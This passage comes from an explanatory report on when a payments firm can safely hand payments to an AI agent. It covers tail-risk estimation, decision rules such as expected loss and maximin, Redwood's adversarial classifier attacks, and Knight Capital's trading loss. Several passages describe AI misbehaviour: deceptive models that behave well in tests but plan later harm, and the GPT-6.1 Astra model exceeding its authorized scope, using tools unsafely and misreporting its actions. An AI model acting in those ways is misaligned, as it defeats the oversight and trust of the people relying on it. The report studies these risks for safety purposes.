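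This method had less bias than the older extrapolation, but its errors varied more from one target to another. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method performed better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. The older method performed better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A firm worried about ruin would therefore probably prefer the older method, although it might not overestimate on a different model.

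Both studies tested systems much simpler than a payments agent. The models had at most four layers, the input words were chosen independently of one another, and the outputs were single tokens (words or pieces of words). Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behavior people worry about usually involves long outputs or actions in the outside world. Angell and colleagues (2026), whose work Parulekar and Liu summarize, have since estimated the chance of harmful full-length answers. They make a model less safe, sample from it and reweight the results to match the original model, which takes far fewer samples than random testing. But each estimate is for one fixed question, so it doesn't show how often such questions will arise.

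### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Searching for a dangerous input can fail completely if the input is hard enough to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but anyone who understands the function can estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

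The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, sets out a research program based on this idea in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. It aims to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. In the paper's example, an AI engineering assistant must never propose something like a doomsday device, and a catastrophe detector classifies each proposal as catastrophic or not. Researchers treat the assistant and detector as one network. They describe the likely range of activations in its first layer, calculate what that implies for the next layer, and continue through to the detector's output.

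Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If an unusual input that activates all 20 features arrives once in a million times, the true probability is at least 10^34 times higher. The researchers therefore need to find the connections between features that matter in rare cases, but they say standard ways of fitting these descriptions may concentrate on typical behavior.

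They argue that even rough estimates could help detect a deceptive model, one that behaves well in tests but plans to cause harm later. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would have a higher chance of catastrophe than a harmless model, even if both chances were too small to observe.

The program had not yet beaten importance sampling in the center's experiments, and the center did not know how to build a good enough catastrophe detector. Parulekar and Liu report that a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues has since calculated probabilities without sampling and sometimes did better than random testing, including on rare events. But the study used networks with random, untrained weights and simple mathematical inputs, so it is not yet evidence about trained language models.

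### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) took a different approach that works with ordinary queries. They estimated the probability that each test query would make the model produce a particular bad output. A tester can often calculate this for a specific text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the text to appear. They then studied how the highest probability in a set of queries rises as the set grows.

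The extrapolation uses −ln(p), where p is the probability that the riskiest query produces the bad output. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln(p) by about the same factor. Suppose p is 1 in a billion for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in a million for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls from 20.7 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. Three more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of a million queries would have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the bad output. A firm that tested only 1,000 queries would probably miss that output in testing but might see it soon after deployment.

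Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, on behavior such as helping with dangerous chemistry or trying to gain power. These forecasts are more useful to a firm than the results on tiny models, but they have limits too. The pattern among the riskiest test queries has to continue among those the firm hasn't tested, and the test queries have to resemble real ones. The firm must also name the bad output in advance, so it can't forecast how often the agent will send money to an unverified account unless it has thought of that failure.

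### Scenarios nobody listed

Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem to estimate the frequency of their "other" category. The theorem adjusts the initial probability of each possible frequency in proportion to how well that frequency predicted the evidence.

Suppose the firm initially considers three frequencies equally likely for an unlisted, ruinous failure: once in 10 years, once in 100 and once in 1,000. If the true frequency is f, the chance of seeing no such failure in T years is e^(-f × T). Weighting the three frequencies by this chance gives:

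| Experience without an unlisted failure | Estimated frequency per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Half a year | 3.6% |
| 10 years | 2.1% |
| 100 years in total across similar agents | 0.4% |

Experience at other firms helps much more than the firm's own first half-year, if their agents are similar enough to count.

Kaplan and Garrick add that an incomplete list of scenarios is not in itself a reason to reject nuclear power, because every alternative has unlisted scenarios too. Keeping the clerks also has unlisted scenarios. But the firm may have decades of experience with clerks and only months with the agent, so it has good reason to assign a higher frequency to the agent's "other" category.

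Their method also tends to underestimate unlisted failures. The analyst adds each one to the list after it happens, so the "other" category shows no recorded failures even if the firm is surprised every year. The firm should also count how many past incidents were missing from the list when they happened. If 3 of the last 10 were missing, it should expect more unlisted failures.

A firm can also try to make the unlisted category smaller. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to do this in *Dark Speculation*. They sort possible catastrophes into three groups: those already observed, those only imagined and those not yet imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios to move events from the third group into the second. A separate team with experience in insurance underwriting then estimates each scenario's probability and cost. The organizers publish the results and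 start another round.

They take as their model an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material at a specific street corner in Atlanta, and gives the time, the wind direction and the amount of explosive. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay. This detail lets them look up which nearby buildings they cover, which they couldn't do if the scenario said only "a terrorist attack".

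Carpenter and colleagues keep the two groups separate so that the underwriters can be skeptical of a vivid story. They also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. If an imagined event happens λ times a year at an average cost of ξ, and the analyst would have considered it anyway with probability π, she underestimates the expected yearly loss by an average of:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

At the payments firm, a supplier's new owner might send updated bank details, and the agent might apply them to 300 unrelated suppliers with similar names. If this happens once in 200 years and costs $2 million, it adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss. An analyst with an even chance of thinking of this scenario would underestimate the expected annual loss by $5,000 on average. The firm should record the scenario as well as the $10,000, because a $2 million loss would ruin the firm.

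This proposal is a theoretical model and does not show that real teams produce good estimates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an estimated loss against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero, whereas underwriters could all be too pessimistic or all be too relaxed. Scenario writers may also favor dramatic scenarios or ones similar to past events, and attackers could learn from anything the organizers publish. Some scenarios may remain unimagined however many rounds the organizers run, and an analyst who has worked through a hundred scenarios may become overconfident about the rest.

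### Whether experts can fill the gap

Someone might object that people often make decisions without test data, and that experts can supply the missing probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick defend a similar view. For them, a probability expresses a state of knowledge, so a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities. A firm that refuses to estimate the chance of ruin still has to decide whether to delegate, and its decision will imply some view of that chance.

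This is a good argument for asking experts, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Suppose they are evenly divided between two estimates of how often a ruinous error occurs, 1 in a billion payments and 1 in 10 million. The firm then runs 300,000 payments without such an error. That result is almost equally likely under either rate, so the weight on 1 in a billion rises only from 50% to 51%, and anyone who is confident in the lower rate after the test was already confident before it.

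Experts learn very slowly from experience at such low probabilities. If an expert gives each of 100 independent scenarios a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, and the true chance is ten times higher, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens in ten years. The nuclear insurers who estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years were about right, but incidents that common eventually provide enough data to check an estimate, which may never be possible for an estimate of 1 in a billion.

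Experts can show their uncertainty more clearly by giving a range instead of a single figure, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with bands. The researchers also recommend leaving an ample margin in the overall assessment for risks that nobody can foresee. If the firm's experts put the chance of ruin between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 a year, the firm should check whether it would still delegate at 1 in 100.

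Experts are more useful when they describe how a failure could happen, because the firm can often check the description. If an expert thinks handwritten bank details will confuse the agent, the firm can test 5,000 such invoices. If another expert says the agent can't pay an account outside the supplier register, the firm can try to make a test copy do so and inspect the code that blocks the payment. Both checks give the firm more to act on than an expert's unsupported estimate of 1 in a million.

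## Choosing between the average, the tail and the worst case

Once the firm has estimated how often an agent errs, how large the losses can be and how much errors cluster, it still has to decide whether to delegate. It can compare agents by their average loss, their losses in bad years or the worst loss they could cause, and these comparisons don't always favor the same agent.

Suppose the payments firm is choosing between two new agents to make its 1,000,000 payments a year. Agent A gets 1% of payments wrong and loses $100 each time. Agent B gets 0.1% wrong. Most of its errors also cost $100, but one in 1,000 costs $500,000. Errors are independent for both agents, and the firm still fails if it loses more than $1.2 million in a year.

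### How often agent B would ruin the firm

Agent A makes about 10,000 errors a year, which cost $1 million. The standard deviation is only about 100 errors, or $10,000, so the annual loss barely changes. The firm would exceed its limit only if A made more than 12,000 errors in a year, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^80.

Agent B makes about 1,000 errors a year. On average, 999 of them cost $100 each and one costs $500,000, so the expected loss is about $600,000 a year. The risk to the firm depends on how many of the large errors happen in the same year.

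Each of B's payments has a 0.001 × 0.001 chance of being a large error, which is 1 in a million. When a great many independent trials each have a tiny chance of producing an event, the number of events closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number is λ, then:

P(k events) = e^(-λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is 1, so the probability of k large errors is 0.368/k!.

| Large errors in the year | Probability | Loss in the year |
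|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | $0.1 million |
| 1 | 36.8% | $0.6 million |
| 2 | 18.4% | $1.1 million |
| 3 | 6.1% | $1.6 million |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | $2.1 million or more |

The firm can survive two large errors in a year but not three, so B has an 8% chance of ruining it each year and about a 57% chance over ten years. But B costs less than A in about 74% of years, so a one-year trial of both agents would most likely show B making a tenth as many errors as A and losing less money.

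### Five rules applied to the two agents

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent | What the firm needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | B | Error rate and true average loss per error |
| Highest expected utility | Depends on how bad failure is | Depends on how bad failure is | A if failing costs more than about $5 million extra | The whole risk curve and a utility function |
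| Lowest expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | $1.02 million | $1.83 million | A | The tail of the risk curve |
| Ceiling of 1% on the yearly chance of ruin | Practically 0% | 8% | A | The ruinous loss and the chance of exceeding it |
| Smallest worst case | Depends on the bound | Depends on the bound | Depends on the bound | The largest possible loss |

Expected loss is a reasonable rule for a company so large that losing $1.6 million would hardly affect it. But if a trial included no large error, B's errors would appear to cost $100 each, when the true average is about $600.

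To use expected utility, the firm has to decide how bad each outcome would be. A simple way is to count every dollar lost equally and add a penalty F if the firm fails. A's total is then $1 million and B's is $0.6 million + 0.08 × F, so the two are equal when F is about $5 million. A firm that would lose $10 million of future profit by failing should therefore choose A, though one whose owners plan to close it next year might reasonably choose B.

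Expected shortfall is the average cost of the worst years. B's worst 5% of years include all those with four or more large errors, which are 1.9% of years and cost about $2.21 million on average. The other 3.1% are years with three large errors, which cost $1.6 million each, so the average across the worst 5% is $1.83 million. The firm has to choose what share of years to average, and B's figure rises to $2.3 million for the worst 1%. A has the lower shortfall for any share up to about 45%.

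If the firm sets a ceiling on the probability of ruin, it rejects any agent above the ceiling and chooses among the rest by expected loss. This is close to how Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint. The rule is easy to explain, but it gives a loss of $1.6 million the same weight as one of $16 million, and the ranking can depend on the exact loss at which ruin begins. If the firm failed at $950,000 instead of $1.2 million, A would ruin it in practically every year and B in only 26% of years.

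The worst-case rule compares the largest possible losses, so the firm can't use it without a bound on them. If each of A's errors can cost at most $100, the firm can lose at most $100 million a year with A. With B it could in principle lose $500 billion, so A looks better. But both figures are far more than the firm has. If the bound is instead what the owners can lose, the two agents tie, because A could make 12,001 errors in a year, enough to wipe the owners out. The rule gives that possibility the same weight as B's 8% chance of failure.

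### When average performance is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when the average is a safe guide. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change and the system starts making mistakes, its developers retrain it on the new cases before the mistakes do much harm in total.

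Christiano's formal version depends on two quantities. One is ρ, the most that a single decision can matter. The other is k, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what has happened. Over T decisions, the aim is to do worse than a well-behaved system by no more than an amount proportional to:

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per decision, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves it. Christiano notes that this guarantee is meaningful only if ρ × k, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for a simple class of learning problems, and he argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

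The payments firm can estimate ρ × k by taking ρ as the largest loss from one payment. For agent A, ρ is $100, so even if every payment started going wrong, losing $1.2 million would take 12,000 payments, or a little over four days' work. If staff can notice and correct such a fault within a day, it loses at most about $274,000. But by December, A's ordinary errors have already cost nearly $1 million, so the firm would have only about 18 hours to correct the fault before total losses reached $1.2 million.

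For agent B, ρ is $500,000, and three payments are enough to ruin the firm. No retraining schedule is fast enough to prevent this. This is a high-stakes setting, in which the system can do unacceptable harm before anyone corrects it.

Worst-case reliability, a bound on how badly the system behaves in any situation it may meet, should therefore govern the decision when two conditions hold:

- The system can do more damage before anyone corrects it than the firm can survive.
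- The firm has no sound basis for saying that the probability of this is below its ceiling.

If the system can't do that much damage before the firm can notice and correct its errors, average reliability is enough, provided the firm does so. If it can, a ceiling on the probability of such damage is enough when the firm has good evidence about that probability. The firm often lacks such evidence, because testing can't establish very low error rates and an attacker can search for the input that does the most harm.

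Christiano warns that a system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. If people don't understand what the system is doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, because retraining only corrects mistakes that someone can recognize.

### Redwood's attempt to eliminate failures

Christiano also proposed an early experiment on the high-stakes problem. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers wanted a system that would never fail catastrophically in use. They used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

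The researchers used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. The researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the new sentence introduced a physical injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each new sentence was to contain an injury and blocked those that scored above a threshold.

The researchers first trained the classifier on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the successful attacks included in its training data.

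| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

People needed about twice as long to fool the trained classifier, but it missed just as many injuries in ordinary stories. Two misses in 2,447 are too few to measure a very low failure rate, since the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 390.

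The researchers' final classifier used a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence it scored above 0.18%, yet human raters liked the results about as much as unfiltered ones. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the story model could write replacements. The payments firm can't replace a difficult invoice with an easier one, so if a similar filter stopped a quarter of its correct payments, clerks would have to review about 250,000 a year.

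Later in 2022, Redwood wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen "well short" of its target and that its original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury and would have let it through.

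Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks instead of getting better at spotting injuries. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote ambiguous cases, and the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The researchers had also retrained the model only once while collecting attacks with their final tool. They did not take the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have produced a better result. They moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

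The classifier was tiny by current standards, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often today's models fail. But the experiment is still a useful warning about how to measure worst-case reliability, because it shows that a system can become harder to attack in the ways its developers tried while staying just as likely to fail in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also refuse to release a model because of its behavior in safety tests, without first estimating the average harm. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and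 telling users what it had done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which also draws on the Journal's report, says the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. The model was also less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the report did not name.

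None of the three articles estimates how often the model would cause harm or how serious the harm would be. They also don't describe OpenAI's standard in detail, so it is unclear whether the company tolerates a low rate of such conduct or none at all. The decision resembles applying a limit more than taking an average, because better performance on difficult tasks did not make up for the failures.

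It makes sense to judge a model on this kind of conduct before it causes any losses. An agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage with one action, which raises ρ. When an agent misreports its actions, people take longer to notice mistakes, which raises k. Either can turn a low-stakes task into a high-stakes one, even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

### Whether expected utility already covers these cases

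The economists who defended expected utility against Peters could make the same defense here. If the firm counts the harm of failing, expected utility favors A whenever that harm is large enough, without a special rule for disasters. On this view, the only mistake is the shortcut of multiplying an error rate by a typical dollar loss.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, went further and argued that worst-case rules are irrational. He was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on maximin, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires her to stay in New York, because dying in a crash is worse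 than having a poor job.

Maximin requires a person to turn down a better job if travelling to it carries any risk of a fatal crash, however small the risk and however much she wants the job. Under expected utility, if the chance of a fatal crash is 1 in 10 million, she should go if the better job is worth more to her than one ten-millionth of the value of staying alive. Harsanyi argues that a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. His underlying objection is that a choice should not depend entirely on one possible outcome, however unlikely it is.

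Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where expected utility would recommend the same option or one almost as good. Where the two rules differ greatly, he always finds expected utility the reasonable one. The tie between A and B supports him, because maximin treats an 8% chance of failure the same as one below 1 in 10^80 and so doesn't help the firm choose.

This objection is right about what the firm should do if it knows the whole distribution. In practice, the firm has to estimate how often B makes large errors, and a small change in that estimate greatly changes the firm's calculated chance of failure.

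| Large errors per year, on average | Expected loss | Chance of failing in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | $0.27 million | 0.5% |
| 1 | $0.6 million | 8% |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 58% |

A firm that saw one large error in a year's trial cannot confidently rule out any of these rows. It can calculate an expected utility by giving each row a weight, but the answer will depend heavily on weights it has little evidence for. A ceiling on the chance of ruin has the same weakness if the firm uses a single best guess of the rate. The ceiling is more useful if the firm requires the chance of ruin to stay below it even at the highest rate its evidence allows, a requirement that B clearly fails.

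### Precaution against every risk

Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for strict regulation of any activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that such a principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

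His examples show how a precaution can create risks of its own. Long tests of new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may be so expensive to meet that local water companies close, and people dig private wells that contain even more arsenic.

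Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable because people notice only some of the risks. They mind the losses a change brings more than the benefits they forgo without it, and they overlook a rule's effects on the rest of the system. A manager who rejects an AI agent because it might send money to a criminal may forget that an employee might do the same.

Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, such as requiring more research when evidence of harm is weak and imposing controls when it is stronger. He also gives an example of people sensibly paying to avoid a rare loss. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is 20 cents lower, at $19.80. Choosing agent A is a similar trade, but the firm accepts $400,000 a year in extra expected losses to avoid an 8% chance of failing, so it needs a stronger reason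 than a general dislike of risk.

In a later article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but described four conditions that make it attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the same advice, because the disaster is either fairly likely or so bad that it is worth preventing even if its probability is tiny. The other two are heavy tails and Knightian uncertainty, where people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) suggests that AI may raise problems of this last kind.

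These exceptions leave room for a narrow worst-case rule. A firm that can't estimate the chance of a ruinous error can still compare the most harm each arrangement could do. Ten clerks who each make a few hundred payments a day can't misdirect a million payments overnight, but an unrestricted agent might. The comparison is useful here because the maximum harm differs between the options. It would not help the firm choose between two agents with the same access to the same bank account.

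### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The firm might know all the probabilities and still reject B, even after including the full cost of failing. Expected utility theorists would call that a mistake, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that it can be rational.

Expected utility theory explains caution by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Buchak thinks this misses a second reason for caution. Someone may value the second $50 as much as the first and still prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100. She may do so because she cares about the least she could end up with, which depends on the whole gamble rather than on any one outcome.

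Her theory adds a risk function, r, to the usual probabilities and utilities. For a gamble with a worse outcome x1 and a better outcome x2, which has probability p:

value = u(x1) + r(p) × [u(x2) − u(x1)]

The person starts with the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is zero for every probability below 1, it is maximin, because an improvement then counts only if it is certain. If r(p) = p² and each dollar adds the same utility, the coin flip is worth 0.5² × $100, or $25. For gambles with more than two outcomes, she starts with the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

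Buchak supports the theory with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities can justify both choices. The first requires 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second requires that sum to be smaller.

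A convex risk function such as p² can account for both. Raising the probability p from 10% to 11% increases p² by 0.0021, but raising it from 99% to 100% increases p² by 0.0199, more than nine times as much. People who choose this way will give up a lot to turn a near certainty into a certainty.

The firm can use the same approach to express how much it cares about bad years. With r(p) = p², an agent's value equals the average result in the worse of two independent years, and with r(p) = p³, the average result in the worst of three.

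| Risk function | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected loss) | $1.00 million | $0.60 million | B |
| r(p) = p² | $1.01 million | $0.86 million | B |
| r(p) = p³ | $1.01 million | $1.02 million | A, narrowly |

These figures include only the money lost in the year, with no penalty if the firm fails, so even a fairly cautious firm would choose B. If failure also costs the firm its future profits, it can be much less cautious and still prefer A.

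Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who choose as Allais described are irrational, or they can redescribe the outcomes so that, for example, winning nothing after giving up a certain million counts as worse than simply winning nothing. Buchak rejects both replies. Even a reviewer who never settles this dispute can learn from it that two people can agree on every probability and every loss and still disagree about delegation. But Buchak's theory doesn't specify which risk function the firm should have, and because it starts from probabilities, it can't replace the missing evidence about rare errors.

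### Judging people by the same rule

The firm also has to apply whichever rule it adopts to its current arrangement. If it refuses to delegate, the payments stay with people, who also make mistakes and sometimes steal. Suppose the firm's clerks lose $0.7 million in an average year and have a 3% chance of losing more than $1.2 million, mostly through fraud.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of failing in a year |
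|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $0.7 million | 3% |
| Agent A | $1.0 million | Practically 0% |
| Agent B | $0.6 million | 8% |

If a firm set a 1% ceiling on the risk of ruin but applied it only to AI agents, it would reject B. It could then keep the clerks because they lose less than A on average, even though their risk of ruin is three times the ceiling. If the firm applied the ceiling to all three, only A would pass, and expected losses would be $300,000 a year higher than with the clerks.

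The firm can have reasons to judge people and agents differently. The 3% for its clerks may be better supported than the 8% for the agent, because it has much longer experience with clerks. The clerks' errors are also less likely to share a single cause. The firm should include both differences in its estimates, with a wider range for the agent, before comparing them with the ceiling. If every arrangement exceeds the ceiling, the firm has to reduce the harm a single failure can do before it delegates.

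## Limiting what one failure can cost

The payments firm cannot practically prove that a ruinous fault is rare enough, but it can arrange its payments so that it would survive the loss from any one fault. In Christiano's terms, a cap on each payment lowers ρ, the most that one decision can matter, and faster review lowers k, the number of decisions the agent makes before anyone corrects it.

### A budget for one fault

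The firm fails if it loses more than $1.2 million in a year, so a single fault must not use up the whole amount. Suppose it reserves $200,000 of that for ordinary errors and wants to survive two serious faults in a year. Each fault can then cost up to $500,000.

The agent pays out about $1.37 million a day, or $57,000 an hour. If a fault misdirects every payment:

loss = $57,000 × hours until someone stops the agent

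The loss reaches $500,000 after 8.8 hours and $1.2 million after about 21 hours. If nobody notices the fault until a supplier asks for its money three days later, the loss reaches $4.1 million. Each row below shows a way to keep the loss within $500,000.

| Control | Time staff take to notice | Setting needed | Cost in delayed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | Up to 8.8 hours | No limit on payments | None, but someone has to watch day and night |
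| Daily cap | 3 days | $167,000 a day | 88% of payments by value need another route |
| Holding period | 1 day | 15.3 hours | Payments leave 15.3 hours later |
| Holding period | 3 days | 63.3 hours | Payments leave 63.3 hours later |
| Review after every $500,000 | Until the next review | A review about every 8.8 hours | Payments wait during each review |

A daily cap on its own is a poor choice for this firm, because if staff are slow to notice a failure, they can only let the agent make an eighth of the payments. A cap on the total paid between reviews is much less restrictive. The firm can give the agent its own bank account with a $500,000 balance and no overdraft, and have a clerk refill it after checking recent payments. The bank then enforces the cap even if the agent's software fails completely.

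At $500 each, $500,000 covers 1,000 payments, and the clerk doesn't need to check them all. If a fault affects a tenth of the payments, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If it affects 1 in 100, the chance is only about a quarter, but the fault costs just $5,000 between reviews, so the firm would lose about $20,000 on average before the clerk found it.

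If each check takes five minutes, a review takes about two and a half hours. Roughly a quarter of payments would come due during a review, and those payments would wait a little over an hour on average. Weekends cause longer delays. If nobody reviews payments from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent stops after $500,000 and about $3.2 million of payments wait until Monday.

### Holding payments before they leave

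A holding period gives staff time to cancel a payment. If the agent schedules each payment H hours before the bank sends it, and staff notice a fault T hours after the first wrong instruction, they can cancel every payment scheduled in the last H hours. The firm then loses $57,000 × (T − H), or nothing if H is at least T.

Holding payments longer reduces the loss only if staff check them for errors before they go out. A supplier doesn't know that its money is going to the wrong account until the payment fails to arrive. If the firm relies on suppliers' complaints, each extra hour of holding also delays the complaints by an hour, so the loss stays the same.

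The cost of holding payments depends on how early invoices arrive. For an invoice due next week, the agent can schedule the payment a day earlier so the supplier still gets its money on time. If every payment arrived a day late, suppliers who borrow at 8% would pay about $110,000 a year in extra interest. The firm could let the agent send up to $50,000 a day of urgent payments without a hold. Even if staff took three days to notice a fault, the firm would lose at most $150,000 through these payments.

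### Capping each payment

A cap on each payment is most useful when losses have a heavy tail. Suppose payments follow the same distribution as the cost of errors in the earlier example, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and an average of $500. If the firm sends every payment above $10,000 to a clerk, the clerk handles about 7 a day. The agent still makes 99.7% of the payments, but the few sent to the clerk account for 58% of the expected loss.

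The cap reduces the agent's average loss per error from $500 to about $208 and makes that average much easier to estimate. Without the cap, the firm would most likely have underestimated the average even after a hundred years. With it, the firm can estimate the average from a single year's 100 errors, with a standard error of about $53. The clerk can still get the large payments wrong, so the firm has to measure those errors separately.

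### Knight Capital's missing limit

The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, shows why a firm also needs a limit on the total. On August 1, Knight's automated order router sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

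The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when customers' orders reached the missed server, the old code started and kept sending orders without counting the shares.

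Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million. That is about $115 per trade, so a cap on the size of each order would have done little to prevent the loss. Knight restricted order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but this control did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. It ended with positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. If trading had stopped automatically at that point, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000, assuming it lost the same proportion of its positions.

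People had chances to intervene but first had to recognize the problem. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails referring to the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees later saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

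Five days after the loss, Knight raised $400 million by selling investors preferred stock convertible into about 73% of its common shares. Knight acknowledged in a filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue. The company survived, but its existing shareholders stood to lose most of their ownership.

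The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule, and Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Before the loss, the rule already required brokers to have controls designed to block orders above a preset total (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight had concluded that it complied after a review in which it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

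Exchanges and brokers also looked for a limit that didn't depend on each broker's own software. The Industry Working Group (2012), which included both, noted that prices hadn't moved enough to trigger the existing circuit breakers, so the trading had continued. The exchanges and other market bodies in the group proposed tracking each broker's total exposure and shutting off its trading once it passed a set limit. Purchases and short sales would be added together, so buying $600 of one stock and shorting $400 of another would count as $1,000. Finextra's *US exchanges to deploy 'kill switches' in the wake of Nasdaq fall-over* reports that US exchanges later agreed to introduce these shutoffs. Some brokers still lack adequate limits of their own. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, lists firms' failure to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds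 among its findings.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

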